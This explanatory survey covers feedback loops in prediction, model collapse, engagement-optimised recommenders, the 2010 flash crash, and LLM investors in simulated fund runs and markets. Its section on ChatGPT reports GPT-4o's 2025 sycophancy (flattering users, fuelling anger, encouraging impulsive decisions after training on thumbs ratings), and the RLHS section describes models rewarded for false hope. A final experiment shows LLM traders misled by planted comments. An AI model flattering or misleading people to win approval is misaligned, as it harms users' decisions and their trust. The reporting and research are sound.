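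*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) studies what happens when the operator's model of the response is wrong. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's summary, part of the extra loss comes from choosing the wrong kind of model, and more data does not remove it. The rest comes from limited data and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. Methods that assume no structure avoid the first part of the loss but can learn extremely slowly, so a roughly correct model may still perform better when data are scarce.

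The operator also needs records in which the amount of cooking shown varies, because otherwise it cannot estimate e from its data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that randomising and recording some predictions can let an operator separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the personal features behind it. For a bank, this would mean randomly varying how it treats similar applicants.

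### Stability from a mixture of models

Most convergence results required people to respond weakly and smoothly to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removed that requirement by letting the operator randomise over several models. The result covers online learning algorithms, which update a model round by round.

An algorithm's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight, on the same data. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that regret per round tends to zero. Farina and Perdomo consider an operator that keeps all T models from such an algorithm and picks one at random for each prediction. They prove that this mixture is stable to within Regret/T, meaning that on the data the mixture produces, no single model's expected loss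 is lower than the mixture's by more than Regret/T.

The school in the earlier example retrained only on the latest year. If it retrains on all years so far, its predictions are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and approach one half, because pupils graduate every second year and one half is the best single prediction for that record. But if the school predicted exactly one half every year, nobody would get help and everyone would drop out. So no single model is stable, but the mixture of models the school uses over the years is.

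The same proof covers several operators whose models influence the same people. An earlier theorem by Narang and colleagues required the squares of the operators' eβ/m values to add up to less than 1. With a value of 0.4 each, six operators would meet that condition and seven would not. Farina and Perdomo require only that each operator's algorithm have sublinear regret.

Under their guarantee, two identical pupils may still receive different predictions because the operator drew different models for them from the mixture. A single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be PPAD-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for doing so.

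The mixture may also be far from optimal, because regret compares models on data that the algorithm's own choices produced. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest possible loss, and they leave open when stability and optimality coincide. In the school example the stable solution is also optimal, yet pupils drop out every second year. If the school always predicted 0, every prediction would be wrong, but every pupil would graduate.

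Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback. But the theorem assumes a bounded loss, and in some cases only that bound stops the feedback. In the cooking example with e = 1.5 and θ capped at 10, retraining pushes θ up to the cap, where the appetite is 16. No lower θ does better on those data, so the model is stable, but only because the cap stops θ from rising further.

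### Models trained on their own output

Generative models, which produce text or images, also change the data their successors train on. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes how AI-generated text enters training data through web pages, and how developers train small "student" models on the output of larger ones. Researchers call the loss of quality from training on model output *model collapse*.

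Random sampling alone can make a model lose rare topics when it is retrained on its own output. Suppose one in 1,000 training texts is about a rare disease, and a model learns that proportion exactly. It then generates 1,000 texts, and its successor is trained only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, and in that case no later generation can recover the topic. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which accumulating errors first pulled the models away from the original data, and rare events later disappeared permanently.

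A model that has collapsed to always writing the same sentence is stable, because retraining it on its own output produces the same model.

Keeping the original data prevents a topic from disappearing from the training data. If the developer adds each generation's 1,000 texts to the original 1,000 instead of replacing them, the text about the disease is still there after nine generations, among 10,000 texts, though the topic's share may have fallen to a tenth of its original level. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that several studies reduced it by accumulating real data instead of replacing it.

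Developers can also add fresh real data in every round. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses this arrangement for a common type of image generator. If 100 of every 1,000 texts are new and human-written, a lost disease has about a one in ten chance of reappearing each round. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a 2023 proof by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. This share acts much like the sensitivity e. If half of the training data are generated, only half of any change in the model carries over into the next round's data.

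Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on data that follow a bell curve, argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from current evidence that small, fixed proportions are not enough, and leaves open how much is needed. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. Some of this disagreement probably arises because researchers define collapse differently. A small share of real data might stop a model from getting worse over successive generations but still leave it unable to improve as its training set grows.

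In practice, people also select which outputs to keep. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes research in which filtering outputs with human feedback or a scoring model can prevent collapse. Retraining then implicitly optimises for whatever the filter selects, so the quality of later models depends on that of the filter.

Developers can protect the original human data only if they can tell it apart from model output, which is increasingly difficult on the web. A company that archived human writing early has a copy that its own models cannot contaminate, but a later entrant has to train on pages already filled with text from other companies' models. Those companies bear little of the resulting harm.

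## What happened when platforms optimised for clicks and quick approval?

A website can use thousands of clicks to judge a change to its ranking algorithm on the same day, but learning whether the change slowly drives visitors away can take months. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) reviews 228 papers from industry and lists clicks, watch time and reading duration among the usual targets of news, video and music services.

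Companies usually compare two versions of a product with an *A/B test*, which randomly gives some users the new version and the rest the old one. Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but the test measures only what happens before it ends. A few companies have kept tests running long enough to see users change their habits.

### How Google measured ad blindness

Google earns money when people click on the ads next to its search results, so showing more ads tends to raise revenue at first. But people who see too many poor ads may learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call *ads blindness*. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that running an A/B test for longer isn't enough to measure this learned effect. The direct effect of showing more ads is often much larger, and it drifts with the seasons and with other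 changes to the site, so even a small drift can hide what users have learned.

They solved this by adding a *post-period*, during which both groups get the same treatment. Suppose one group sees two ads per search for three months while another sees three, and Google then shows everyone two. If the second group now clicks on 1.9% of the ads and the first on 2%, the gap can't come from the current ads, which are the same for both. The second group must have learned to click less during the previous three months.

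A post-period gives results only after the treatment ends, so the researchers added another comparison. Each day, they gave the new version, for that day only, to a new random group of users who normally saw the old one. In the example, this group and the long-term group both see three ads today, but only the long-term group has seen three ads for weeks. The difference in their clicks measures learning during the treatment. Better ads made users more willing to click. Across ten changes to the ads system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

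A short test can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an extra ad raises revenue by 5% immediately but eventually makes people 7% less likely to click, with half of that drop occurring within 60 days. After a two-week test, revenue is still up by 3.9%. It returns to its original level after about 99 days and ends up more than 2% below that level.

In 2011, Google changed the auction that selects and orders its ads to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. The effects of user learning were strong on smartphones, where the company cut the number of ads by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business. They accept that short A/B tests might support the idea that more ads mean more money, so a manager relying on such tests might have rejected the change. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015)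 suggest that other websites could also show fewer ads with a neutral or even positive long-term effect on business.

A typical study took about three months, so even Google had few results to build a predictive model from. The researchers could predict the effects of many changes to ad quality and quantity, but found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict. Their experiments also couldn't measure how advertisers reacted.

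A study of Facebook users examined whether ads make the service worth less to them. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how large platforms keep a *holdout group* away from all their experimental changes to measure the combined effect over a long period. Facebook's holdout included people who saw no ads in their feeds. The study's public registration, which has the same title, reports no significant difference in how much users with and without ads valued Facebook.

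This is consistent with Google's finding. Somebody who has learned to skip ads may lose little by seeing more of them. Too many ads reduce people's willingness to click, which Google and its advertisers depend on, but the audience may stay and be about as content as before.

### A year with fewer notifications

Notifications bring people back to an app within minutes, so cutting them looks harmful in a short test. In a post quoted by *Analytics at Meta* (2023), data scientists at Meta describe an experiment in which some Facebook users received only a few notifications. Usage fell at first, but the team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so it continued the experiment for a year. Usage gradually recovered and ended higher than under the normal policy.

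Like a fishery owner who closes an overfished stock, Facebook accepted an early loss in exchange for a later gain. The data scientists attribute the gain to people opening the app more often on their own because they were interrupted less. But *Analytics at Meta* gives only the direction of the changes, without percentages or the number of users, so we can't tell whether the final gain was large.

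Instagram, which Meta also owns, reduced notifications by changing what its algorithm predicted. A model that predicts clicks favours people who click a lot, including those who would have opened the app anyway. Suppose Ana opens Instagram on 90% of days with a notification and 88% without one, while Ben opens it on 30% with one and 10% without. Ana is more likely to open the app after a notification, but the notification raises Ben's chance of opening it by 20 percentage points and hers by only 2. Meta (2022) reports that when Instagram chose notifications by this increase instead of by predicted clicks, it sent substantially fewer with no decline in engagement.

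A platform that sends too many notifications can completely lose the ability to reach people that way. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) warns that repeated notifications about the same creators can feel like spam and make people more likely to turn notifications off. Instagram would then need to persuade those people to turn them back on without being able to send them a notification.

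### When creators leave

A recommender also depends on the people who make what it recommends. In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (2020), Martin Mladenov, Elliot Creager and colleagues study a platform whose creators leave unless they attract enough engagement. Always giving each user the best available match can then leave users with less choice later.

In a simple example, a site has 100 viewers and two creators, Anna, who cooks, and Ben, who makes furniture. Anna is the favourite of 75 viewers and Ben of 25. Each creator needs at least 30 viewers a month to continue. Viewers get 10 points of enjoyment from their favourite creator and 3 from the other, except for five of Anna's fans, who would get 9 from Ben.

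If the site sends every viewer to their favourite creator, total enjoyment in the first month is 1,000 points. Ben has only 25 viewers, so he quits, and the total falls to 825 a month from then on. If the site instead sends Ben the five viewers who like him almost as much as they like Anna, both creators stay and the total is 995 every month. Over a year, the second approach produces 11,940 points, compared with 10,075 for the first.

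Keeping a creator isn't always worthwhile. If Ben needed 60 viewers, the site would have to send him 30 people who don't much like furniture videos, and the monthly total would fall to 785. The site would do better to let him go, although his 25 fans would bear the whole loss.

A short A/B test would probably miss this problem. Favourites-first looks better by 5 points while Ben is still uploading, and he may not quit until the test is over. If both versions of the recommender use the same creators, his departure also affects both groups of viewers, so comparing them won't reveal the damage. After he leaves, the site can record furniture fans watching cooking clips, but not the clicks that his unmade videos would have received.

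Mladenov and colleagues show that recommending each user's favourites first performs poorly even in a simple model. They frame the alternative as a problem of matching users to creators so that each creator who stays has a minimum audience. Their results come from theory and simulation, so they don't establish how many creators real platforms lose by putting favourites first.

### Why two measures of diversity disagree

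Even if every creator stays, recommendations can concentrate attention on a few of them. Researchers have reached conflicting findings on whether recommenders broaden or narrow each person's choices. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* that the findings differ partly because of when researchers measure the effect.

Researchers built simulations from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. For each choice, a simulated user either picked from 20 recommendations, with a probability called the *adoption rate*, or chose independently. The researchers tested eight recommenders at five adoption rates from 0 to 1 and retrained them on the simulated choices over 24 monthly periods.

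The researchers measured variety with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if a person consumes their items equally often and approaches 1 if almost all their consumption goes to one item. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their consumption much more evenly. The effect on Amazon was mild and varied between recommenders. But when they followed users over time, consumption became less even at every adoption rate.

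Both results can be true. Suppose the coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.6 among people who never follow recommendations, and from 0.3 to 0.5 among people who always do. At the end, the followers' habits are more varied than the others' but less varied than they were at the start.

Barlacchi and colleagues go too far in calling the apparent increase in individual diversity illusory. In their simulation, consumption narrows even among users who never take a recommendation. When users choose independently, the model draws 40% of their options from their own past favourites and 40% from popular items, so some of the narrowing comes from their habits. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing users with and without it in the same month, and on Last.fm individual diversity is higher with it. Measurements over time show whether the audience's consumption is narrowing, but not whether the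 recommender is the cause.

The coefficient can also improve without anyone discovering anything new. With one of the recommenders, Last.fm users spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

The effect on the whole market was clearer, at least on Amazon. With the recommender that concentrated purchases the most, the Gini coefficient across all items rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. When adoption rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, grew by 36%, while purchases of an electrical outlet fell by 86.4%. A recommender that looked for items similar to a customer's earlier purchases caused much less concentration. The simulation kept unpopular items on sale, whereas a real seller might withdraw a product that lost 86% of its sales.

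### Early signals of a later return

Platforms can't wait a year before every decision, so they look for a *surrogate*, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) searched for surrogates at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins.

The researchers studied people who had visited on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They examined what people did on a given day before becoming regular visitors, defined as being active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% made that change. The researchers combined 174 measurements of behaviour into about 1,000 candidate measures. Given one person who became a regular and one who didn't, their model correctly identified which was which 65 to 70% of the time, compared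 with 50% for guessing.

Clicks seemed to predict that a person would become a regular user until the researchers adjusted for how many Pins the person had seen. Someone who scrolls past 500 Pins and clicks on 10 produces more clicks than someone who sees 50 and clicks on 5, but is less interested in each Pin. After the adjustment, clicking more than usual was associated with a lower chance of becoming a regular user. Glancing at many different topics also changed from a good sign to a bad one. Saving Pins, exploring related ones and engaging deeply with varied topics remained good signs.

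These are correlations, and people who save Pins may already like Pinterest more, so the team tested the signals in A/B experiments, most of which lasted about a month. A recommender that gave credit for later downloads and screenshots in the same session increased sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%.

In another test, Pinterest lowered the ranking of Pins that people were likely to open and abandon within one second. Results on the home page improved overall, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and returning less often. These users decide faster, and even a half-second visit could signal real interest from them. Pinterest kept the one-second limit for its core users and lowered it to half a second for everyone else. In a month-long test of the new version, time spent rose by 0.35% and the return figures were positive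 for both groups.

The harm did not show in the average because the same signal meant different things for different people. A company that checks a surrogate only across its audience as a whole can therefore drive away the occasional visitors it most needs to win over.

### ChatGPT learns to please

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to tell people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the problem in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* on 2 May.

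In this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the process makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

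When users give an answer a thumbs-up, they usually do so soon after reading it. Someone who plans to quit her job may, long before her savings run out, approve of an answer that calls the plan brave. OpenAI wrote in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's update did well in offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. It launched the update based on the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test measured approval, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well.

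OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results were good.

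Neither post separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings would have done alone. The changes were also unusually easy to reverse, because OpenAI still had the old model. A video site can restore an old ranking algorithm just as quickly, but creators who left in the meantime may not come back.

### Feedback after the outcome

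Three months before that update, in *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues proposed a way to make feedback less immediate. They argue that people who rate advice straight away are rating their own prediction of how it will turn out. The advice can influence that prediction, so training may reward a model for creating false hope.

A shopping assistant might not know whether a television has a certain feature. If it says yes, the customer is delighted and gives the assistant five stars. A week later, she discovers that the feature is missing and would give it one star, but training has already used her first rating.

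Waiting for real outcomes would make training very slow. Liang and colleagues instead use *hindsight simulation*, in which a language model simulates what happens after the advice and the evaluator sees the simulated outcome before giving a rating. In tests on shopping, restaurant and online-course advice, models trained this way served users' goals substantially better than models trained on immediate ratings, and people who evaluated the results agreed.

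The method depends on what the simulation includes. A simulated purchase can reveal a missing feature within a few lines of text. Simulating how a year of flattering conversations would affect someone's friendships is much harder, and nobody knows which outcomes an evaluator should see. The tests also covered narrow tasks, so they do not show whether hindsight ratings would have prevented the problem with GPT-4o.

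### When engagement is a fair guide

Engagement can still be a useful measure. People often watch, click on and return to things because they like them, and a recommender that finds those things helps its users. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much Netflix's recommender contributes, using the viewing histories of two million American subscribers and a catalogue of about 7,000 titles.

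Researchers built a model of what people choose to watch on Netflix and used it to predict the effects of simpler recommenders. Engagement would fall by 4% with the type of algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier, by 12% if the site just recommended popular titles, and by 16% with random recommendations. The older algorithm and the popularity list would also greatly reduce the variety of what people watched. To check the model, the researchers compared its predictions with the results of a randomised experiment that made some kinds of titles more or less prominent, and found a correlation of 0.86.

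The researchers also asked why people who received a recommendation for a title were more likely to watch it than the average user without one. About 51% of the gap arose because they were already more interested in the title, and 42% because the recommender had picked people whom a recommendation would influence more. Only 7% came from the effect that a recommendation would have on anybody. Netflix's gains therefore seem to come mainly from matching titles to users well, which is more reassuring for users than if the site could make anyone watch anything by putting it at the top.

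These estimates support using engagement as a business measure. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, cite earlier research linking engagement and variety to satisfaction and retention. They expect higher retention to reflect some benefit to users, but decline to make precise claims about how much users gain.

Retention can also rise for reasons that have little to do with whether users benefit. Someone may keep a subscription because cancelling is a nuisance, or open an app every hour out of habit. A recommender trained to bring people back can even raise retention by changing what they want. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, point out that temptation and habit make people's choices an imperfect guide to their welfare. An app that counts visits would record a success even in their example of a user who follows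 an influencer's recommendation to a highly rated restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and leaves wishing she had gone to a café nearby.

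## What happens to a market when many algorithms react to the same signal?

An investment fund can limit its losses by selling when prices start to fall. The rule works well as long as few others follow it. If many funds do, their sales push the price down further, and the fall triggers more sales.

Suppose ten funds each hold a block of the same share, and selling one block lowers the price by 1 euro. The first fund sells if the price falls to 99 euros, the second at 98, and so on down to 90. Bad news then lowers the price from 100 to 99. The first fund sells, which lowers the price to 98 and triggers the second. The selling continues until the price is 89, so an initial fall of 1 euro has led to a total fall of 11.

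If the funds had set their limits 2 euros apart, at 99, 97, 95 and so on, the first sale would have taken the price to 98 and the chain would have stopped there. But this protection depends on *liquidity*, the amount that people can trade without moving the price much. Liquidity often shrinks when prices fall, because buyers withdraw. If each block then moves the price by 2 euros instead of 1, all ten funds sell and the price ends at 79.

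The funds don't need to communicate for this to happen, because they all watch the same price. Better foresight doesn't necessarily help, because a fund that expects the others to sell has a good reason to sell first.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, an event now known as the *flash crash*. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American securities and futures markets, investigated it together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report.

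Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5%. Many of them traded the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in 20 minutes. The company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale, when it combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time.

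Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If the traders then pass the same contracts back and forth, volume can double without any new long-term buyers, and the program sells 1,800.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long, were probably among the buyers of the first contracts that afternoon. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual maximum, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Volume rose, so the fund company's program sold faster. The price of the E-Mini fell by about 3% in four minutes.

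Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 E-Mini contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, although the selling program kept running until about 2:51.

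By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after extreme price moves so that staff could check the data and the risks. These systems paused at about the same time. Some firms came back with worse prices, and a significant number withdrew. Orders to sell at whatever price was available were then matched with *stub quotes*, placeholder offers far from any realistic price, and some shares sold for a cent.

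Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But over 98% of the shares traded in that period sold within 10% of their 2:40 price, and most prices were back to normal by about 3:00.

Pausing is about the most cautious thing a trading program can do. One firm's pause may hardly affect the market, but when many firms pause at the same time, sellers can't find buyers. The exchange's five-second halt did not have this effect because it stopped both buyers and sellers.

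### Who was to blame?

The joint report did not name the fund company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the firm said its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day. That daily share is a poor guide to the minutes when its program was aiming for 9% of trading in a market with few buyers.

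Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The program alone sold 35,000, so without it long-term investors would have bought slightly more than they sold. This comparison somewhat overstates the program's role, because the low price probably attracted some of the buyers.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined trading records for individual accounts and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders when buyers were scarce. The joint report's account of the trigger drew partly on an early version of their analysis, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

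In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) saw no single culprit. In *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, Varma (2010) complained that five months of work had produced impressive graphs but few convincing explanations. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but how much the orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

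### Thirty investors and one fund

The fund company's program in 2010 followed a fixed rule. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests algorithms that learn or reason. It puts them in the place of investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund.

Fifty investors hold one share each. Thirty of them choose at the same time whether to redeem their share or stay, while the other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1. To pay it, the fund has to sell assets in a hurry, which uses up 1.25 of its assets for each 1 it pays out. The rest earns a return that depends on the strength of the economy, θ, which is at most 1. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

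2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

If nobody redeems, staying pays 2θ, which is better than the 1 from redeeming if θ is above 0.5. If the other 29 active investors all redeem, the fund has 13.75 in assets left for 21 investors, and staying pays only about 1.31θ. Staying is then better only if θ is above about 0.76 (Anand and colleagues give 0.77).

Between those two levels, each investor does best by doing what they expect the others to do. At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if everyone else stays but 0.79 if the other 29 redeem. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are therefore both equilibria, although all 30 are better off if everyone stays.

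The researchers first filled the fund with Q-learning investors, which learn by trial and error and keep a running estimate of what each action is worth at each level of θ. The investors played 500,000 rounds, trying random actions often at first and less often over time. The payoff arrives within the round, so a longer horizon would not have changed their choices.

In separate runs, all 30 active investors were copies of R1, a large language model from DeepSeek. Each copy read a description of the game, including the payoff formula, and made one decision.

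The table gives the share of the 30 investors that redeemed:

| θ | Equilibrium in theory | Q-learning | Q-learning, if the fund can default | LLM, with or without default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All | All | All | All |
| 0.5 to 0.56 | All or none | All | All | Some |
| 0.56 to 0.77 | All or none | None | All | Some, but fewer as θ rises |
| 0.77 to about 0.85 | None | None | All or most | None |
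| Above about 0.85 | None | None | Few or none | None |

Without default, the Q-learning investors switched from redeeming to staying at θ = 0.558. At that value, an investor would be indifferent between the two if each of the other 29 decided by coin toss. A likely reason is that the others experiment a lot early in training, so their choices are roughly random.

### How the Q-learning investors learned to leave

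In the version with default, the fund earns double with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return is still 2θ, so investors who care only about the average return should behave as before. The LLM investors calculated the average and hardly changed their behaviour. The Q-learning investors started redeeming even at levels of θ where staying was better regardless of what the others did.

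If θ = 0.8 and everybody stays, the payoff is 2 in four rounds out of five and 0 in the other, when there is a default, for an average of 1.6. After each round, an investor moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. If the estimate starts at 1.6, four defaults in a row lower it to 1.05, and a fifth lowers it to 0.94, which is less than the certain payoff of 1. The chance of five defaults in any five rounds is about 1 in 3,000, but over tens of thousands of rounds such a run is almost certain to happen.

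The investor then redeems every time and gets 1. It can correct an estimate that is too low only by staying, but it now stays only when it experiments, which it does less and less often. A default also affects everyone who stayed in that round, so the investors' estimates fall together, and each investor that leaves lowers the payoff for those that remain.

Anand and colleagues explain this with the *hot stove effect*, a term Denrell and March introduced in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

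At θ = 0.8, the investors first learned to stay and later drifted back towards redeeming. A developer who stopped the test early would have approved them. Giving less weight to each new payoff delayed the drift but didn't remove its cause. Making defaults less severe helped more. When a defaulting fund still paid 0.75 and the average return was unchanged, the investors switched to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower.

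Constant experimentation would also give the investors a better estimate of the value of staying. Anand and colleagues consider this unrealistic because experiments cost money, and a fund manager would struggle to justify continued random trades to clients.

### Why identical language models disagreed

The 30 LLM investors were copies of the same model with the same instructions, and the researchers had set its randomness to the minimum. Even so, at θ = 0.55, some stayed while others redeemed. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change the model's decision.

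The researchers used another LLM to sort the investors' written reasoning. Investors that expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for the group stayed. Those that expected the others to play safe redeemed, as did those that thought both choices equally likely or prepared for the worst. The investors almost always calculated correctly how many redemptions would make staying unprofitable, but they disagreed about how many to expect, which neither the instructions nor the theory determines.

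When Anand and colleagues removed all references to funds and investing from the instructions, more of the models expected the others to stay, and fewer redeemed. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback has made LLMs cautious in financial situations.

In a further experiment, each investor saw only a *private signal*, equal to θ plus its own small random error. This should produce a single equilibrium. An investor with a signal of 0.51 knows that others probably have signals below 0.5 and will redeem, which makes staying less attractive to it as well. An investor with a slightly higher signal must allow for that, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from investors with very high signals, who will certainly stay. The two lines of reasoning meet at a signal of about 0.57, below which investors redeem.

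When signals were private, all 30 LLM investors expected the others to follow a cut-off of this kind. In one run at θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed, but this time they split because their signals differed. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a short summary by the same researchers, describes the models as taking the same action, but it would be more accurate to say they followed the same rule.

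That summary also describes the Q-learning investors as unresponsive to private signals, which doesn't match the full paper. With precise signals they behaved much as theory predicts, and with noisier ones they redeemed too often. Because their signals differed, some stayed in the fund when others left, which prevented a complete run.

Private signals made the LLM investors more predictable but did not make the fund safe. With θ between 0.5 and 0.57, many of them would still leave, even though the fund would have paid everyone more if they had stayed.

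### Do LLM traders follow the herd?

A trader who copies others may be acting sensibly. Suppose a share's price stays fixed and each investor gets a private hint, right 70% of the time, about whether to buy it. The first two investors get hints to buy, and do. The third gets a hint not to buy, but can infer the first two hints from the earlier purchases, so buying is still the better bet. Every later investor is in the same position, so a hundred people may buy because of two hints.

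In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a study for the US Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with LLMs in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information and made more rational decisions than humans, which could mean fewer price bubbles. But explicit instructions to maximise profit, which a trading firm is quite likely to give, could lead the models to herd when herding was optimal.

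In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a conference discussion of the study, Liu notes that AI could increase or reduce herding, and that the effect on stability is also uncertain. LLMs may be less biased than people, or they may have picked up people's biases.

### More capable models, more similar trades

If traders make unrelated mistakes, the mistakes largely cancel out in a big market. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, study what happens when they don't. They divide each trade into a corrective part, which responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average remainder across N traders is

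(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't. In their data, the variance was 0.021 with one model and couldn't fall below about 0.010 however many models traded. If the remainders had been independent, 100 traders would have reduced it to 0.0002.

The researchers gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability had more similar remainders. Whether the same company had made both models made no significant difference to the similarity, so using models from several suppliers might add little diversity to a market.

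This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, most of them small, so they are not independent observations. The remainder also includes any response to recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. Capable models may respond to these in similar ways because those responses are sensible. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder can reflect good reasoning, although they sometimes call it error.

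They then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one LLM. With each of the three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the LLM's share of traders grew, because the copies' shared judgement was correct.

In another version, every LLM trader received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. When the value rose to 120, a trader that relied on the comments would put it at roughly 90 and sell at 100, when it should have bought. In a market of only LLM traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with mixed, neutral comments to 68% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Anthropic's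 Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how well they follow instructions. It used copies of one model at a time, which would have agreed closely at any level of ability. The experiment shows that shared false information can make LLM traders harmful, but it does not directly test whether greater capability increases the harm.

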